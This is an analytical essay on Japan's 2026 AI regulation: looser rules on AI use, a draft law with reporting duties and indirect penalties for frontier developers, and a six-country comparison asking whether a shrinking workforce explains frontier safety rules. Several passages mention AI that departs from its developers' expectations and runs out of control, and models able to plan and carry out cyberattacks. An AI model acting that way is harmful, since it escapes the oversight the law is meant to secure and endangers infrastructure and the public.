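In August the National Police Agency revised its criteria for letting walking robots use public sidewalks in trials. The health ministry was considering whether one doctor, rather than at least two, could read the images from public health screenings, provided accuracy did not suffer. If a town screened 6,000 residents and a doctor needed a minute for each resident's image, dropping the second reader would cut the total reading time from 200 hours to 100. But the second reader also catches mistakes, so patients would be as safe as before only if something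 else, such as AI, caught them.

Ministers were also considering AI's role in jobs that the law reserves for licensed professionals. In August the justice ministry published its view of how the ban on unlicensed legal work applies to AI legal services, and the council wanted similar guidance for other professions. On November 24 a panel of legal experts and AI companies discussed draft principles under which officials would split tasks such as auditing and drafting documents into steps and decide which steps AI could do. Humans would keep final responsibility. The panel aimed to settle the principles by the end of 2026 and to discuss liability for AI's mistakes until about June 2027, according to Tin Tức's *Nhật Bản xây dựng nguyên tắc cải cách AI và kỹ thuật số*, a Vietnamese report from Tokyo.

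Under the panel's timetable, the government may already be encouraging tax advisers to use AI in early 2027 without having settled who should pay if the AI makes a costly error.

On December 5, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* that the government wanted to review more than 16,000 laws, regulations and other rules to make room for AI. That figure doesn't indicate how much will change, since officials can review a rule and keep it.

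A separate body, the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council, was discussing rules that hold back AI and self-driving vehicles, and aimed to finish its recommendations around May 2027. News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* lists the council's aims as economic growth and the revival of regional communities. Takaichi asked its members to focus on measures that would carry out her growth strategy. Labor shortages were therefore only one reason for reform, even for rules on AI use.

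The government's main stated reason for relaxing consent requirements for personal data was competition with other countries. In June 2026, Hisashi Matsumoto, then digital minister, defended the bill by warning that Japan could become an "AI colony" if it fell behind (Stanciuc, 2026, *Japan risks becoming an 'AI colony', its digital minister warns*). The resulting law lets companies share personal data without consent if they use it only for AI development and other work that counts as producing statistics.

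The same law introduced penalties for companies that break the conditions. The Japan News' *Japan Govt Seeks to Boost AI Development With Looser Data Protection Regulations* (2026) reported that in January officials were considering penalties equal to the profits a company made from misusing large amounts of data. The government loosened rules on ordinary use of data while tightening control over abuse, and it took a similar approach to AI in the autumn.

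### Why voluntary cooperation was no longer enough

Politicians in the ruling LDP had been asking for closer checks on frontier AI since before the first plan. *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), an urgent proposal from the party's AI subcommittee dated December 19, called for developers around the world to voluntarily commission Japan's AI Safety Institute to evaluate their frontier models before announcing or releasing them. It also called for a stronger ability to evaluate AI for cyberattacks and cyberdefense.

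In 2026 the subcommittee asked the government to consider penalties for companies that ignore requests for reports. Its main concerns were deepfakes and foreign AI services that produce images resembling Japanese anime and manga characters. The 2025 Act does not let officials force the companies behind such services to explain themselves. According to Asia Today's *日자민, AI법 벌칙 검토* (2026), the subcommittee feared that Japan would get less information than the European Union, which can punish companies that refuse to supply it.

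The politicians considered penalties compatible with wider AI use. In the same proposals, they asked for special zones to speed up the introduction of AI robots and for support for Japanese AI for self-driving cars. The LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), dated May 19, includes a section whose title calls for a shift from the strength of regulation to the design of trust.

Over the same months, AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks became a pressing concern. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, allowing only selected organizations to use it to secure their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was less certain.

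The cabinet did not name Mythos or any other model in the July plan, so Mythos's part in the decision is inferred from the timing and the subject. But ministers described agents that could find weaknesses in a system, then plan, carry out and revise an attack without help. They wanted to use the same abilities for defense. Under the Project YATA-Shield package, ministries were to use frontier AI to search critical government systems for flaws, and were to alert operators of critical infrastructure.

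Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is at least seven times the earlier daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, though the figures alone cannot show how many.

The working group that prepared the amendment first met on October 28. Nihon Jiji Shimbun summarizes the group's papers and minutes in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). The group's seven members included Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai, three of the five volunteers who had proposed fines for frontier developers in February 2024. The other four were the constitutional lawyer George Shishido, who chaired the group; a computer scientist; the head of the AI company ABEJA; and a representative of Keidanren, the business federation.

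Shishido had raised his own concern six days earlier, in a paper for the new reform council, that AI that repeatedly improves itself could destabilize society. He wanted a legal basis for the government to receive reports from developers so that it could assess the situation quickly.

At the first meeting, members found gaps in Article 16 of the 2025 Act, which allows the government to investigate and advise. It applies once someone's rights have been violated, so officials may be unable to demand a report when serious harm is likely but hasn't happened yet. Industry-specific laws don't fill the gap, because they mostly regulate how people use a product and have little to do with how developers train and test models.

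Article 16 had also failed in practice. In an outline dated November 18, the working group disclosed that some companies had not cooperated with government investigations under it, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026). The group did not name the companies or the investigations, so it is unclear whether the companies were foreign. The volunteers of 2024 had predicted that a government without legal powers would struggle to get answers.

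The working group also pointed out that by late 2026 the European Union and several American states, including California, had imposed duties on frontier developers, so a Japanese law would no longer require much of global companies beyond what they already did. In November Takaichi told an AI security conference hosted by the French government that Japan would review the AI Act and related systems.

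Japan's working-age population was shrinking both when parliament left penalties out of the 2025 Act and when the working group put them back in, so the decline does not explain the change. The reasons were the danger of AI, the failed investigations and the example of other countries.

### Whom the November draft covers

On October 22, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara set year-end deadlines for the principles on AI use and for a plan to relieve labor shortages, but none for the review of the AI Act, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *AI・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026). In the same speech, he assigned the labor shortage to one minister and the AI Act to another, and did not suggest that the two conflicted. The working group discussed a first draft on November 11, circulated an outline on November 18 and presented the draft amendment on November 27, less than five weeks after its first meeting.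 This safety proposal was ready before the principles and the labor plan, although a bill still has to pass parliament.

The group kept the law narrow by sorting AI by performance and by risk. It saw a strong need for binding rules only where a highly capable system poses a severe risk of cyberattacks, terrorism using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or unexpected AI behavior that causes serious disruption. Everything else would remain under existing laws and guidelines.

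The duties would apply only to services that are capable enough to play a central role in causing severe harm and have enough users in Japan for that harm to be possible there. They would cover both Japanese and foreign providers. The draft names no companies, but Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that the drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

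The law would barely affect most of the tools the government hopes will make up for missing workers. The working group was considering an exemption for services that are low-risk by design, such as those specialized for one purpose. This would probably cover software that controls a lifting robot in a nursing home. The group was also reluctant to place the same duties on companies that build products on someone else's model. If a care provider bought a scheduling assistant based on a frontier model, the model's developer would be responsible for its safeguards.

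### Duties, orders and penalties

The Argentine news site Infobae gives the most detailed account of the November 27 draft, based largely on a report by the site Startup Fortune. Providers would have to block answers that help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons of the kinds the group listed. They would also have to tell the government when they detect serious harm or a specific risk of it. The details would go into government guidelines, which officials can update as models change.

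The Japanese news agency Kyodo stressed a different danger, writing that the amendment is meant to deal with threats such as AI that departs from its developers' expectations and runs out of control (*日本拟修改人工智能法*, republished by Sina, 2026). Blocking dangerous answers does little against a system that acts on its own, so this aim depends more on the general duty to take safety measures and on the reports.

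Infobae also cites a report in the South Korean newspaper Seoul Economic Daily that providers would have to verify the identity or attributes of people who use AI with strong hacking abilities. Ministers want infrastructure operators to use frontier AI to search their own systems for flaws, but an attacker could type exactly the same request. With the check, a provider could help a user who works for a power company and refuse an attacker. Small businesses might find the check a nuisance, and it could slow legitimate use.

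A company that neglected its safeguards would not be punished for that alone. The government would act in steps:

1. Officials ask the company for information, and the company must answer.
2. If its safeguards are inadequate, the government recommends a correction.
3. If the company ignores the recommendation without a valid reason, the government orders the correction.
4. If the company disobeys the order, or refuses to answer a request for information, it can face a penalty.

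If a chatbot helps a criminal write software that shuts down a hospital's computers, the provider must report the attack once it detects the chatbot's role. Officials can then ask what filters the provider had, recommend better ones and, if necessary, order it to adopt them. They cannot fine the provider for having had weak filters at the time of the attack.

The working group calls these "indirect" penalties and rejected direct ones for what companies do or fail to do in developing and using AI. It mainly wanted to ensure that the government could gather information quickly in a crisis. The design suits that purpose because it gives companies a strong reason to answer officials' questions. It gives them less reason to spend money on safeguards in advance, because a first serious failure leads only to a recommendation under this law.

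It is less clear whether a company that never reports an incident would be penalized. The November 18 outline included penalties for violating the duty to report, which could cover failing to report as well as refusing to answer. Infobae's account of the later draft mentions penalties only for refusing requests and disobeying orders.

The penalties closely resemble those the volunteers proposed in 2024. The volunteers also listed specific duties, such as outside testing and protecting unreleased models from theft, but no account of the November draft mentions such duties or a requirement to test a model before release. The government could perhaps add some of them through the guidelines on safety measures.

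### What stays voluntary and what is undecided

The government would keep relying on existing laws and voluntary guidelines for most AI risks. The working group wrote on November 18 that regulating AI development and use as such would be inappropriate, and that the national policy of promoting AI did not need to change.

Intellectual property was the concern that first led the LDP to ask for penalties, but the amendment covers only much graver harms. An anime studio whose characters appear in AI-generated videos would therefore gain little from it. In August the government presented a code on AI and intellectual property, under which companies would publish information about their training data. The code has no legal force. A company that accepts it must either comply or explain why it does not, according to Jiji Press' *AI事業者は学習データ開示* (2026).

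Several of the most important numbers are missing from the draft. The table compares the Japanese draft with the foreign rules that the working group and its staff considered. The thresholds and foreign fines come from Nihon Jiji Shimbun's summary of the group's papers, and the deadlines and the reported Japanese fine come from Infobae.

| Issue | Japan's draft, November 27, 2026 | Foreign rules |
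|---|---|---|
| Which models count as highly capable | No figure; training compute is a possible measure | EU: presumed risky from 10^25 operations; California and other US states: from 10^26 |
| Deadline for reporting serious harm | Not set | California: usually 15 days; New York and Illinois: 72 hours, from 2027 |
| Maximum fine | Not set; the newspaper Nikkei reports up to 100 million yen (about $627,000) | EU: 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million; US states: up to $1 million |

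The draft says only that the government should set the penalty by reference to other Japanese digital laws. If Nikkei's figure is right, the maximum would be about 30 times South Korea's and somewhat below that of the American states. It would still be small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, so the government would depend on companies wanting to avoid a public order against them.

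The threshold matters more than the fine because it determines whether the law covers anyone. One member of the working group repeated the study group's 2024 objection to compute thresholds, but concluded that officials should also measure what a model can do. A capability test would need an institute able to run it, and according to the draft, the AI Safety Institute might carry out technical investigations.

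The number of Japanese users that would bring a service under the law is also undecided, as is whether the government could inspect companies' premises. Nikkei had reported that companies with weak safeguards could face inspections, but in the November 27 text the drafters proposed only to consider whether the government needs that power and, if so, to limit it and protect trade secrets.

The government planned to consult the public and submit a bill to the ordinary session of parliament in 2027, which normally opens in January. State minister Akihisa Shiozaki had told the working group's first meeting that simply debating whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer enough.

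### Who urged caution

On November 11 the working group heard from three American companies (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) and three Japanese ones (NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company that develops language models). OpenAI and Sakana AI submitted their papers confidentially.

Google asked the government to avoid rigid rules for frontier AI and any duties that apply before a company releases a model. It wanted incident reporting to fit in with existing reporting on cyberattacks and to cover only cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. The draft appears to include no duties before release, but it goes further than Google wanted on reporting by also requiring companies to warn the government of specific risks. The draft's approach to reporting is better, because a report that arrives too late to prevent damage is of little use to officials.

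SB Intuitions worried about trade secrets and unnecessary paperwork. It also thought that companies taking precautions in Japan would bear most of the cost if the law could not reach foreign providers, a concern some members of the working group shared. The November 18 outline addressed this concern by covering foreign services with enough users in Japan, but the government still has to show that it can enforce an order against a company with no staff in the country.

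Other members feared that companies would hold back if unclear criteria left them unsure whether the law applied to them. The study group had used a similar argument against penalties in 2024, but in 2026 the working group treated it as a reason for clear thresholds. Members also warned against using an AI law for every AI risk, since privacy law and industry regulations already cover many of them.

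Other proposals called for more oversight. One suggestion at the first meeting was to consider emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety is at stake. Anthropic told the group that developers' voluntary efforts were insufficient, and supported clear rules and government oversight limited to developers of the most advanced models. It favored mandatory incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept one another's evaluations, and Japan to count reports under the Hiroshima process toward the legal duty. Anthropic would benefit from rules that require its rivals to take precautions it already takes, but its proposal would have given the government more information than the draft does.

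In the published accounts, the companies and the members who urged caution raised concerns about cost, secrecy, uncertainty and fairness between domestic and foreign firms, but did not argue that safety duties would worsen Japan's labor shortage. The working group justified a narrow law by citing the need to promote research and strengthen international competitiveness.

Open-weight models may be the hardest problem because anyone can download and run them. A member of the working group asked how the law would deal with a model whose developer is unknown. Google wanted the same safety standards for all providers, whether or not their models are open. But the draft's sequence of requests, recommendations and orders works only if there is a company to receive them. If a criminal runs a downloaded model on a private computer, no provider can block the answer or report the harm.

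## Does demography explain the rules? Comparing countries and other causes

Japan's government drafted duties and penalties for frontier developers while its workforce was still shrinking. This is evidence against the claim that population decline keeps safety rules weak, but this one policy reversal could be an exception.

The best evidence that demography explains the rules would be an official who dropped or softened a frontier safety rule and gave the labor shortage as the reason. Weaker evidence would be governments with shrinking workforces passing frontier rules later, or with smaller penalties, than governments with growing ones. Evidence against the claim would be countries with similar population trends choosing very different rules, countries with opposite trends choosing similar ones, or a government changing its rules while its population trend stayed the same.

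No official quoted in the Japanese, South Korean or Indian records gave the labor shortage as a reason to spare frontier developers. But Japan's working group heard from AI companies behind closed doors on November 11, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS, and two of those companies kept their papers confidential.

### Six countries in late 2026

The comparison also includes Germany, China and the United States. Germany is aging and must apply the EU's AI Act. China is also aging and regulates public AI services strictly. The United States leads in frontier AI, and its working-age population is nearly flat. The EU and American thresholds and fines come from Nihon Jiji Shimbun's summary of a comparison prepared for Japan's working group.

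| Country | Workforce trend | Official framing | Rules on use | Job-protection rules | Frontier safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Shrinking since 1995 | Labor shortages; lagging behind rivals | Loosening for trucks, robots and some licensed work | None; retraining | Voluntary; bill with penalties planned for 2027 |
| South Korea | Shrinking by 1% a year | Becoming a top-three AI power | Duties for high-impact AI; fines mostly on hold | None nationally; bills pending | In force from 10^26 operations, with two other conditions; fines up to 30 million won, mostly on hold |
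| India | Growing | Jobs and innovation | Sector regulators; new duties on deepfakes | Advisory group only | None; consultation paper overdue |
| Germany | Shrinking as baby boomers retire | Competitiveness; shortage of skilled workers | EU duties for many high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 | Employers must consult works councils about AI | EU law in force, stricter from 10^25 operations; fines up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
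| China | Shrinking since the mid-2010s | Industrial strength; rivalry with the United States | Registration and security checks for many public AI services; labels | General limits on dismissal | No separate law apparent; some checks before launch |
| United States | Nearly flat | Race with China | State driving laws; existing federal regulators | Some union contracts | No federal statute; California and other states regulate from 10^26 operations, with penalties up to $1 million |

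The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and disclose information about their training data. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations must also evaluate them and report serious incidents. These duties apply in Germany, although in November 2023 Germany, France and Italy jointly proposed codes of conduct for developers of general-purpose models instead of binding rules. The three governments argued that the risks lie in how people use AI, and they wanted to protect European start-ups such as France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. France's population is younger than Germany's or Italy's, yet all three governments took the same position for the same commercial reason.

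China's government also wants rapid adoption, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for AI use across the economy. But since 2023, companies whose public AI services could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Tonomura and colleagues, the volunteers who proposed fines for frontier developers in Japan, listed China with Europe and the United States as places moving to regulate frontier models. This overstates the similarity, because the Chinese checks mostly concern political content and social stability, not weapons or loss of control. Still, China shows that a government with a shrinking workforce can impose duties before launch while pushing companies to adopt AI.

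In the United States, federal policy has changed with the president. An October 2023 order required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report on their training to the government, and Donald Trump repealed it in January 2025. California then set its own duties for frontier developers, and New York and Illinois will follow in 2027.

Job protection does not follow demography either. Since 2021, German employers have had to consult works councils, which represent employees, about planned uses of AI, even though the country's workforce is shrinking. In December 2025, Beijing's labor authorities publicized an arbitration ruling that replacing a worker with AI was not a lawful reason for dismissal. American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts won limits on port automation in a contract that took effect in 2025, whereas Hyundai's union failed to win a veto over robots.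 Union strength and older labor laws seem to matter more than the number of young workers.

### Is the shrinking workforce an emergency, and AI the remedy?

Japan's government describes the fall in its workforce as an emergency and AI as a remedy, but it also presents AI as an answer to two other problems. In the Cabinet Office's July 2026 slides, population decline appears next to business investment that has stayed at 80–90 trillion yen for 30 years, and real wages per person that rose only about 3% in that time, compared with about 50% in the United States. A country with a growing population could also have stagnant investment and wages.

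South Korean officials sometimes present AI this way, but their main plans emphasize international rank and manufacturing strength more. India's economists thought demography should divide countries, with aging economies using AI to replace missing workers and India protecting jobs. Their comparison describes the difference between Japanese and Indian official language well, but it fits South Korea less well, where the president expects robots to leave most people struggling to find work.

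### What would a frontier rule delay?

The claim also depends on delay being harmful, and the harm differs greatly between kinds of rules. If a traffic law requires a driver in every truck, software cannot replace any of a freight company's drivers, however good it becomes. A safety test for a new frontier model delays only that model.

Suppose Japan made developers wait a month for safety checks before each release, and this delayed the entire expected gain from AI by a month. If AI adds 0.2 percentage points to growth each year, output in later years would be about 0.017% lower. In an economy of 600 trillion yen, that is 100 billion yen a year, or roughly 800 yen per resident. The actual loss would be much smaller, because hospitals and factories would keep using the previous model while they waited. Japan's November draft does not appear to impose any duties before release, so it should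 slow adoption even less. The identity check for users of AI with strong hacking abilities would hardly affect nursing homes.

A developer could refuse to offer its models in Japan at all, which would cost far more. In the published accounts, the companies that spoke to the working group asked for narrower duties but did not threaten to leave.

### How officials judge binding rules

Kushida makes the best scholarly case that demography affects regulation. He writes that Japan's aging creates "favorable political and regulatory dynamics" for developing and spreading new technology, citing industries such as construction, transport and elder care, where the relevant rules govern how technology is used. Japan's reforms since then support his argument. For example, Tin Tức reports that the draft principles of November 2026 have officials treat AI as the starting point when they redesign laws.

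Labor shortages are not necessary for such reforms, however. Several American states allowed driverless cars on public roads years before Japan did, while the American workforce was still growing.

Japanese officials also do not treat every binding rule as an obstacle. In June 2026, seven members of the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council, which looks for rules that hold back growth, wrote that modernizing regulation should not mean simply loosening it. They wanted new or stricter rules where risks justified them, and more money and staff for enforcement.

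Current Japanese law does not make clear whether the user, the service provider or the developer is responsible if an AI agent books the wrong hotel or fails to cancel a reservation (Jiji Press, *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability*). People may avoid agents until they know who would pay for such mistakes. A binding liability rule could therefore increase adoption, although a badly designed one could make developers withdraw useful products.

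Politicians made a similar argument about safety in general. The LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), which the party's AI team published two months after the volunteers' proposal, presents safety as promoting both AI use and research. The team preferred voluntary action, backed by guidelines and only as much binding law as necessary. This position leaves room for a narrow law on frontier models and gives no reason to think the labor shortage ruled one out.

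In slides from November 2025, the Cabinet Office again justified the AI Promotion Act by citing Japan's lag in AI and public anxiety about the technology. The study group that prepared the Act had heard from Yamato Transport, a parcel company in an industry short of drivers. But in its interim report of February 2025, the group never used the shortage of drivers, or of workers in general, as an argument against penalties.

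Demography does not explain the rules for frontier developers, which matter most for frontier safety. Officials judged rules on the use of AI partly by whether they slowed adoption. But the recorded arguments about frontier developers concerned innovation, compliance costs, trade secrets and competitiveness, which can all be concerns without a shrinking workforce.

### The order in which frontier rules arrived

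South Korea's record is evidence against the idea that shrinking workforces delay frontier AI rules. Its fertility rate is far below Japan's and its workforce is shrinking faster, yet its duties for developers of the largest models took effect in January 2026, ten months before Japan had a draft. According to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), South Korean lawmakers first introduced a basic AI bill in July 2020. That was about two years after the working-age population peaked, and they kept working on the law as the workforce shrank.

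India's government also relied on voluntary measures for frontier developers, and in late 2025 its position was very close to Japan's. Both governments preferred existing laws and guidelines, and each planned to rely on a small safety institute without power over developers. Because India's workforce is growing, a labor shortage cannot explain these similarities.

Japan then moved in 11 months from its first AI plan, which relied on voluntary efforts, to a draft with penalties. Its working-age population kept shrinking slowly throughout. That decline could have made the government hesitate for years, but it cannot explain why the hesitation ended when it did.

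The three Asian democracies also moved toward stricter rules within a few months. In August 2026, a South Korean lawmaker proposed that the state designate dangerous models. India's technology minister said in early October that the time had come to regulate, and Japan's working group first met later that month. Because the three populations differ so much, a common outside cause is more likely than demography, and the obvious candidate is AI's growing ability to help with cyberattacks. Jiji Press' *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan* links the early revision of Japan's plan to rapid advances in AI, including the introduction of Claude Mythos.

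### Does the framing shape the details instead?

Talk of labor shortages could still affect rules on frontier AI without preventing them. It might lead officials to write the rules narrowly, set low fines, delay enforcement and keep voluntary action as the default. Japan and South Korea have done several of these things.

This version is harder to test, because governments without labor shortages make many of the same choices. California's law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and India has kept its AI rules voluntary so far. The EU gave companies more time before its rules for high-risk AI apply, though aging there is moderate and uneven.

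Fines differ more. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the EU maximum would be $600 million, and California's is $1 million. The reported Japanese maximum is close to California's, so demography isn't needed to explain it. South Korea's fine is unusually low, and aging might have contributed, but the ministry's stated reasons were to promote the industry and reduce its costs.

The best evidence for the reply comes from the exceptions that Japan's working group was considering, which would protect many of the tools meant to make up for missing workers. But the group cited the need for innovation as its reason for being cautious about regulating companies that build on another firm's model. The exceptions also make sense on safety grounds, because the original developer can do the most about dangerous capabilities.

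The framing could also work earlier, by influencing which proposals people make. Politicians who often hear that hospitals and farms need AI may never suggest a strict law, so officials would have none to reject. That is plausible for job protection in Japan, where few people have proposed limits on replacing workers. It is less plausible for frontier safety, because volunteers close to the ruling party proposed fines in 2024 and the government proposed penalties in 2026.

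### The wish to catch up

There is more direct evidence that a wish to catch up with the leading AI countries influenced the rules. This wish appears in the official reasons for Japan's 2025 Act, in South Korea's goal of becoming a top-three AI power, and in the joint position of Germany, France and Italy. Tanabe notes that American and Chinese developers lead in general-purpose models, while Japan has limited computing power and much less private investment. A government in that position might avoid laws that could discourage domestic developers.

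Japan's parliament also aimed to boost AI development when it loosened the consent rules for personal data on July 10, 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development*. Four opposition parties voted against the bill, arguing that it could disadvantage the public.

But Japan was still behind when it changed course on frontier safety, as ministers had conceded in the July 2026 plan. The wish to catch up, like demography, therefore does not explain the timing well. It explains the scope better, because strict duties limited to the most capable services would mostly affect leading foreign companies and leave smaller domestic developers alone.

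### Foreign models and American pressure

Dependence on foreign models can lead a government towards either weaker or stricter rules. Officials may ask little of the companies that make the models because they fear losing access to the best systems. They may also seek legal powers because they fear depending on systems they know nothing about. The second fear had more influence on Japan's 2026 draft. Some companies had refused to cooperate with voluntary investigations, and ministers also wanted to avoid depending too heavily on any one country or company.

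Pressure from Washington is a plausible cause but harder to trace. In October 2025 Japan and South Korea each signed a technology agreement with the United States that endorsed AI policy favorable to innovation. The next month South Korea promised, as part of a trade deal, that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. The published commitment mentioned online platforms and network fees, not the AI Basic Act. Still, the promise gave the South Korean government an extra reason to defer fines.

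Neither government gave up its plans, though. South Korea's Act took effect two months later, including the requirement that large foreign companies appoint a local representative. Japan's draft could cover Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to a South Korean report cited by Infobae. Japan could tell American officials that the duties were aimed at risky services from any country.

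American influence has also encouraged regulation. Japan's volunteers adapted their list of duties from commitments that American developers had made to the White House, and South Korea's threshold of 10^26 operations matches the one in the repealed American order. By late 2026, Japan's working group could cite California's law as evidence that its proposal would not burden global companies much.

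### Lobbying and the habit of soft law

Companies had good access to the people who wrote Japan's 2025 Act. Nine of the 15 witnesses who spoke to the study group represented companies, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, and none represented a labor union. About a quarter of the 38 organizations that commented on the draft report were foreign companies or their Japanese subsidiaries, according to the government's summary of the comments. The study group shared companies' concern about excessive burdens, but access alone does not show that companies got what they wanted.

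Companies had mixed success in 2026. The working group's outline included several things they wanted, such as consistency with foreign rules, protection of trade secrets and no duplicate paperwork, but it also included binding duties and penalties. The Japan Association of New Economy complained that the consultation on the July plan was very short, and said it had made a similar complaint about the government's earlier AI guidelines. These complaints suggest that industry did not dictate the policy.

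South Korean companies have won more time and may win narrower duties. Sim Jae-min (2026) reports in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* that Frederico Costa, an Amazon Web Services policy chief, praised South Korea for using the first year of its AI law for guidance instead of enforcement. Costa cited research in which European companies spent about 40% of their technology budgets on complying with regulation, and companies unsure of their duties cut planned AI investment by about 20%. Those figures are a reason to write clear rules, but they are weak evidence about frontier safety duties, which apply to very few developers. The Federation of Korean Industries also asked for clearer and narrower duties. The reasons Jo Min-gyo reports concern legal uncertainty and companies' roles, not the supply of workers.

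Japan's habit of governing by soft law may be the best single explanation for the 2025 Act. Mondaq's *Overview Of Japan's AI Governance* describes a system that relies mostly on guidelines and existing laws. Companies still take guidance seriously. The law firm One Asia Lawyers counts only one article in the Act that really addresses businesses, but warns clients against concluding that they need do nothing.

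The same habit helps explain why Japan changed course. The study group had accepted in February 2025 that the state should use binding rules where it could not expect companies to act on their own. Its table of AI risks and the existing laws that covered them listed no law for AI that escapes human control and disrupts society. By late 2026 some companies had refused to answer the government's questions, and officials were more worried about AI behaving unexpectedly. The working group could therefore propose penalties without abandoning the 2025 reasoning.

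This explanation does not apply well to other countries. South Korea prefers guidance before enforcement, but it wrote duties and fines into law from the start. China regulates public AI services before launch, for reasons more to do with political control than with demography.

### What six countries can show

Six countries are too few to separate these causes statistically. If exactly two of the six had binding frontier rules, and those two were India and the United States, the only ones without a shrinking workforce, the pattern would match the demographic claim perfectly. But there are 15 ways to choose two countries from six, so chance would produce that match one time in 15. The actual pattern is far from a perfect match.

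The result also depends on how one classifies countries. Germany has binding rules only because it belongs to the EU, and its government had asked for weaker ones. The United States has binding rules in some states but no federal statute. Japan will change groups if parliament passes the bill. Governments also copy each other, so California and South Korea did not choose their shared threshold of 10^26 operations independently.

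Comparing Japan, South Korea and Germany also cannot separate the effect of aging on their rules from the effect of wanting to catch up, because all three are aging and behind the leaders in frontier AI. The table has only one country for each of the other combinations. China is aging and close to the frontier, India is young and behind, and the United States leads without a shrinking workforce.

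Comparing Japan with itself over time avoids some of these problems, because its language, legal system and population trend stayed almost the same across the proposal for fines in February 2024, the decision against penalties that December and the draft of November 2026. Over that period, the models became more capable, the government gained experience of companies that would not cooperate, and it had more foreign laws it could follow. These changes came close together, so even the Japanese case cannot show how much each one mattered.
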